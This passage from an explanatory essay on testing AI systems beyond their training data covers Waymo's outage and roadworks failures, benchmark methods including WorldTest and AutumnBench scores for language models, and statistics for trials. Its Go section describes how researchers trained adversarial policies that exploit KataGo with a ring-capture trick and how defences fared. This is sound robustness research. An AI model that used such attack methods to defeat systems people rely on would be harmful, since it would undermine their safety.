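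Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not have revealed this problem. The car would stop, request remote assistance, get a prompt answer and cross, and the tester would record a success. In the blackout, many cars needed an answer at once, so each car's delay depended on what the others were doing. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some robotaxis were blocking others, and remote assistance may have trouble clearing such a jam if it treats every car as independent.

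In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, said the disruption appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, but the driving software also affected the remote team's workload because it determined how often a car requested confirmation. A car that was more confident at dark signals would have made fewer requests, but it might also have crossed when a person would have told it to wait.

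Waymo has since changed both parts. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also tell its cars that a region has lost power, so each car no longer has to discover the outage itself. Its product director told the hearing that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a safety check, and Waymo's account includes no error rate for crossings without confirmation.

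The delays led to 63 manual retrievals and left at least three cars directly hindering emergency services, by the count of the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's executives told the hearing that in San Francisco, crashes causing serious injury are 88% less common with their cars than with human drivers. Even if that comparison is fair, it counts only crashes, not stopped cars that block fire engines.

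Some reports disagree with Waymo's filing. SFCTA refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse the number of stops with the number of cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* says the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, but it also reports Waymo's explanation that requests overwhelmed the remote team. Waymo's written account does not mention a loss of contact. If some cars also lost contact, hiring more remote assistants would not have helped them.

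The outage also forced police to direct traffic by hand and two rail services to cut back operations. None of these accounts compares how long robotaxis and human drivers waited at dark signals, so the event doesn't show which coped better. It still supports the concern about uniform failures, because hundreds of cars depended on the same small team at the same time.

Later incidents involved the driving itself. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 after its software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that Waymo paused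 its service in the city the same month, when several cars could not get through streets flooded by a storm. The company had already paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

More remote assistants would not have prevented a car from misreading a closed road. The reports don't establish whether Waymo's training data lacked such closures or the software failed on cases it had trained for. But the department says November's freeway incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, so success on the earlier cases did not make the cars reliable around roadworks.

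## How to test generalisation beyond the training data

Repeating the roadwork incidents from May could have shown Waymo whether its correction worked on those cases, but not how its cars would handle the next construction zone. To learn that, a tester has to create conditions the system has not encountered. Researchers do this in six main ways to answer different questions.

| Method | Question | Strength | Blind spot |
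|---|---|---|---|
| Change one factor | Which property does the system depend on? | Ties a failure to a cause | Combined changes, and factors nobody listed |
| Simplify the task, with people as a control | Does the system fail even when the task gets easier? | Rules out greater difficulty | A wrong strategy and an unfamiliar image can look alike |
| Disturb the agent midway | Can it recover from states it would not enter by itself? | Needs no new environment | The rules stay the same |
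| Ask new questions about a familiar environment | Has it learned how the environment works, or only one task? | Covers knowledge that the training task did not need | Poor reasoning can hide a good model |
| Use unseen games | How quickly can it learn new rules? | Memorised solutions help less | Novelty is hard to prove if the training data are secret |
| Search for the worst case | How badly can an opponent make it fail? | Finds failures that random trials miss | Gives no frequency, and a failed search proves little |

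### Altering the task or disturbing the agent

To test one factor of variation, the tester runs the same starting positions and random seeds in the original environment and in a copy where only that factor differs. Maes and colleagues built a platform that can do this for physical properties such as mass, density and friction, as well as for colours and shapes. Testing several sizes of change is better than testing one. If a policy works with the camera turned by 5 degrees but fails at 20, a single test at 20 degrees would not show that the policy can handle smaller changes.

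Testing seven factors one at a time takes seven tests, but testing every pair takes 21 and every triple takes 35. On a real robot, testing random combinations of all seven factors is more practical. These tests estimate how often a mixture of changes causes failure, and the single-factor tests help to explain why.

Testers can misjudge what makes a task easier, so a simplified task should also be given to human players as a control, as Blüml and colleagues did with their Atari games. For a disturbance such as the Manhattan detours, the success rate in trials with exactly one detour is more useful than the average over all trials.

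### WorldTest: explore first, then answer by acting

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, want to test knowledge of a whole environment instead of success at one task. In the six-intersection town, "where does this trip go after B?" concerns a single trip. "Can a car still reach F if the street from B to C closes?" depends on the whole street network, and the researchers call such a question an environment-level query. Their protocol, WorldTest, turns queries into tasks that an agent answers by acting, so nobody has to inspect its internals or grade a written explanation. A run has four steps:

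1. The tester tells the agent what type of task to expect, but not the details, such as the goal.
2. The agent explores the environment without any reward. It can return the environment to its initial state whenever it likes, and it decides when to stop.
3. The tester draws the details at random and derives a test environment from the original one, for instance by changing a rule, hiding part of the view or adding a goal.
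4. The agent acts in the test environment, and its score depends only on what it does there.

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, most of them 16 by 16 cells. They include simulations of plant growth and sandcastles, and the game Nim. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results by chance. The player can press an arrow key, click on a cell or wait. Each world comes with three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

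- In masked-frame prediction, the agent steps through a recording in which a mask covers part of the grid towards the end. It then picks the contents of the covered part from six options.
- In change detection, one rule changes while the agent is acting, and the agent has to name the first frame that the old rules cannot explain.
- In planning, the agent has to produce a given pattern in part of the grid, without being able to reset.

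Warrier and colleagues compare these tasks to judging when the food in a covered pot is done, noticing that someone has moved the knives, and planning a set of recipes. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Player | Masked frames | Change detection | Planning | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 39.9 |
| o3 | 27.9 | 22.2 | 32.6 | 27.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 9.5 | 34.9 | 25.6 |
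| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6 | 11.6 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5 | 7.7 | 20.9 | 15.7 |
| Random choices | 16.7 | – | 39.9 | – |
| People | – | – | – | 90.2 |

The human score for each task is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, drawn from 517 people recruited online. The researchers used this instead of an average because some participants seemed to make little effort. If only five of the 20 people solve an all-or-nothing task, its human score is still 1. If everyone had a 40% chance of solving each such task, at least five of 20 would succeed about 95% of the time, so the human score would be about 95%. A model of the same ability gets only one attempt per task, so it would score 40%. The gap between the human score of 90.2% and Opus 4.6's 39.9% therefore probably overstates how far the model was behind a typical person.

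A baseline agent that acted at random for up to 1,000 steps solved more planning tasks than any model except Opus 4.6. This comparison is rough because the models may have taken far fewer steps.

In change detection, an answer at *x* times the correct frame number scores 1.377/(1 − *x*e⁻ˣ) − 1.178. The score is 0.71 for *x* = 2 and never falls below about 0.2. Random actions triggered the change within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases, so an agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then named the last frame would average at least 0.16 without knowing any rule, which is more than three of the six models scored.

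A low score does not prove that the agent has a poor world model. Warrier and colleagues also tested a program that had the true rules of every world and answered with simple procedures, such as searching up to ten moves ahead for planning. This program did significantly worse than the human benchmark on all three kinds of task.

The records of exploration are more informative about why the models failed. People reset every world at least once, and after a reset they tended to repeat nearly the same actions, as someone would to isolate the effect of one change. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. In one world, it concluded that the arrow keys controlled a blue cell. It checked whether the cell also moved by itself, but it used a "step" command that had no visible effect, and its exploration notes record no use of the wait action. In the test recording, the cell moved while nobody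 pressed anything. People triggered 92.5% of the worlds' conditional rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the five models first tested. Models tended to score higher in worlds where they had triggered more of these rules. The researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that better use of resets causes better scores.

Newer models have since far surpassed Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, so its AutumnBench score may be outdated too.

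### The case for novel games

*Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests of generalisation change too little about the game. A new level, a different colour or stronger gravity leaves the game's structure intact, so an agent can often succeed with the model it already has. They define a novel game as one in which the rules, the properties of objects or the goal are initially unknown or hidden, or change during play, and the agent has to infer them from limited interaction.

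They describe this inference in Bayesian terms:

*P*(Ω | *e*) ∝ *P*(*e* | Ω₁) *P*(Ω₁ | Ω₂) …

Here *e* stands for the agent's observations, Ω₁ for its model of the present environment, and Ω₂ and higher levels for more general knowledge. Someone who moves to a new city needs a new street map (Ω₁) but keeps their understanding of physics (Ω₂), which makes some maps more plausible than others even before they explore the city. A novel game tests how well an agent uses Ω₂ to build a new Ω₁ from few observations. Ying and colleagues therefore want testers to measure how efficiently the agent builds its model and how the model changes, as well as the final score. Two agents may both finish with a 90% win rate even though one needed 20 actions of practice and the other needed 20,000.

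The main difficulty is showing that a game is new to the agent. Developers seldom publish their training data, and 14 of AutumnBench's 43 worlds mirror known board or puzzle games. A game also stops being new once developers can train on it or on similar games, so Ying and colleagues call for games that keep changing. They also criticise earlier benchmarks for having simple structures, often written in a small special-purpose language. Warrier and colleagues say AutumnBench meets Ying and colleagues' criteria for novel games, but it also uses such a language, and its worlds have at most a handful of object types.

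### Searching for the worst case in Go

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other networks solely to beat KataGo.

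The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It looks ahead by using KataGo's network to predict the replies, so the attacker must be able to query that network but does not need its weights. Training starts against an early, weak version of KataGo and moves to stronger ones as the adversary improves.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

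Researchers repeated the search against the repaired program. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without lookahead, and 1,007 of 1,052 when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting much stronger than any human player. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The rules of Go are the same as in training, so this is a covariate shift towards positions that KataGo judges badly.

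Amateurs easily beat this adversary, so it does not win by being good at Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a newer version. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that same version, even though KataGo searched more in these games.

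In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. KataGo's network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often an adversary trained against each program won when the program used 65,536 search steps per move.

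| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (version of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries used some form of ring. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. It beat a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 search steps per move.

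The defences did make attacks harder. A new adversary trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games at 512 steps per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack is easy, but none of their defences withstood a newly trained attack. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn to judge these rings.

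They also mention a network that combined convolutions with a transformer and was more robust on a set of ring positions, though still vulnerable. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tests another such network, ResTNet, against the ring-building adversary from the original study. That adversary learned by playing KataGo, so a good result against it would not show that ResTNet could withstand an adversary trained against ResTNet.

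A tester can also look for an agent's failures without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for game situations in which an agent does badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best example found in each of many categories, so it produces a varied collection of failures. MADRID needs no training and works with any type of agent. However, a real opponent may be unable to bring about some of the situations it finds.

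### Average and worst case

An average score weights each condition by its frequency, while a worst-case score is the lowest success rate under any condition the tester allows. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its ordinary games but only 4% of games against the ring attack, which one opponent in 10,000 uses. The attack lowers its average win rate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. But an opponent who knows the attack and wants to win will use it every time, and KataGo will lose 96% of those games.

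Average performance is the right measure when nothing selects the test conditions for their effect on the system, as with weather. Worst-case performance matters when something does select them, such as a fraudster or a planner that searches its own world model for promising actions. A worst-case test must limit what can change, because no agent can reach a destination if every street into it is closed. Regret is a better measure than success here, since it is zero when no agent could have done better.

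A worst-case search can prove that a weakness exists but not that there is none, so the result of a failed search should include how much effort went into it. Tseng and colleagues report how much computation each attack needed as a share of the computation used to train the defended program.

### How many trials are enough

If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 5.7 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 69% to 91%. For two policies with success rates near 80% and 50 trials each, the standard error of the difference is 8 points, so chance could easily produce a 10-point gap. Wang and colleagues' adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million search steps per move and 72% of 50 games when it used ten million. The difference has a standard error of 8.4 points, so these games alone do not show that the extra search helped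 KataGo.

Pairing trials by using the same starting positions before and after a change gives a more precise estimate of its effect. Suppose a policy succeeds from 45 of 50 positions before the change and from 35 of the same 50 afterwards, with ten successes lost and none gained. The standard error of the drop is 5.7 percentage points, compared with 7.7 if the two sets of positions were unrelated. Testers who check many factors should also expect false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if no factor has any effect.

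The simple formula for the standard error fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 50 successes in 50 trials, it gives zero. Wang and colleagues use 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contain every success rate for which the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one and the probability of a result at least as low are both 2.5% or more. For 50 out of 50, the interval is 92.9% to 100%.

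A series of trials with no failures can be used to estimate how high the failure rate *f* could still be. The chance of 300 independent trials without a failure is (1 − *f*)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *f* is 0.99%. After 300 such trials, the failure rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials.

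An upper limit on the failure rate holds only for the conditions that the trials sampled, so a correctly calculated limit may not hold when the opponent changes. After the passing repair, KataGo won 1,000 games against the first adversary, which put its failure rate against that adversary below 0.3%. It then lost every game to the second adversary when playing without lookahead. After training on ring positions, KataGo won 50 games against the old adversary, a result compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Further training of that adversary raised the rate to 47%.

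The trials also have to be independent. If a robot completes 30 trials in each of ten kitchens and the result depends mostly on the kitchen, the 300 trials give little more information than ten independent ones. If the robot never fails in those ten kitchens, it could still fail in up to 26% of kitchens, at 95% confidence.

Scores also need to be adjusted so that random play counts as zero. If *M* is the agent's score, *R* the score of random play and *B* that of a reference player, the adjusted score is (*M* − *R*)/(*B* − *R*). In masked-frame prediction, random guessing scores 16.7% on average and a perfect player scores 100%, so Opus 4.6's 44.2% becomes 33%. The two Gemini models' 25.6% becomes 11%, and guessing on all 43 tasks would give a raw score of at least 25.6% about 9% of the time. When *M* is measured on an altered version of a game, *R* has to be measured on that version too,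 as in the Atari experiments.

### A protocol

1. Write down the claim before testing. It should name the version of the system, the task, the conditions and the required success rate or regret. For the town, it could be "reaches F within one minute of the best possible time on 99% of trips when any one street is closed and a route remains".
2. List the changes that are likely in use, with help from incident records and people who do the work. For each change, note whether the agent is told about it, can discover it safely, or has no way of knowing.
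3. Check for leaks. Developers may train on a public test deliberately, or by accident when copies of it circulate online. Keep some test cases private, as Warrier and colleagues do, and create others after the system's training has ended. If the system does much better on public cases than on private ones of equal difficulty, discount the public score. Retire private cases once anyone has used their results to improve the system.
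4. Choose the baselines, including the unaltered environment under the same procedure, random play and, where possible, an agent that knows the true rules. If people take part, give them the same instructions and practice as the agent, and report their average as well as their best results.
5. Fix the number of trials in advance. Use the same starting positions in the original and altered versions, and spread the trials over many independent scenes.
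6. Test the agent frozen, with no change to its weights and with its memory cleared between trials. A language model can learn from its notes and conversation history even when its weights are fixed, so clear those too.
7. Test it again with learning allowed, under a fixed budget of actions. Record the first attempt separately, and count any mistake that would be irreversible outside the simulator. Don't apply the 3/*n* rule to these trials, because an agent that learns from one trial to the next does not produce independent results.
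8. Start with single changes and disturbances, then go on to random combinations. If the claim is about understanding the environment or learning new rules, add new questions or unseen games.
9. Search for the worst case with a stated budget. After every repair, train or run a new search against the repaired system, since replaying the old attack tests only the old weakness.
10. Publish the raw counts with their intervals and baselines, the size of each change, the prompts and harness, what the agent could remember, any known overlap with its training data, and the effort spent on the search. Include the failed trials, and list the conditions from step 2 that nobody tested.
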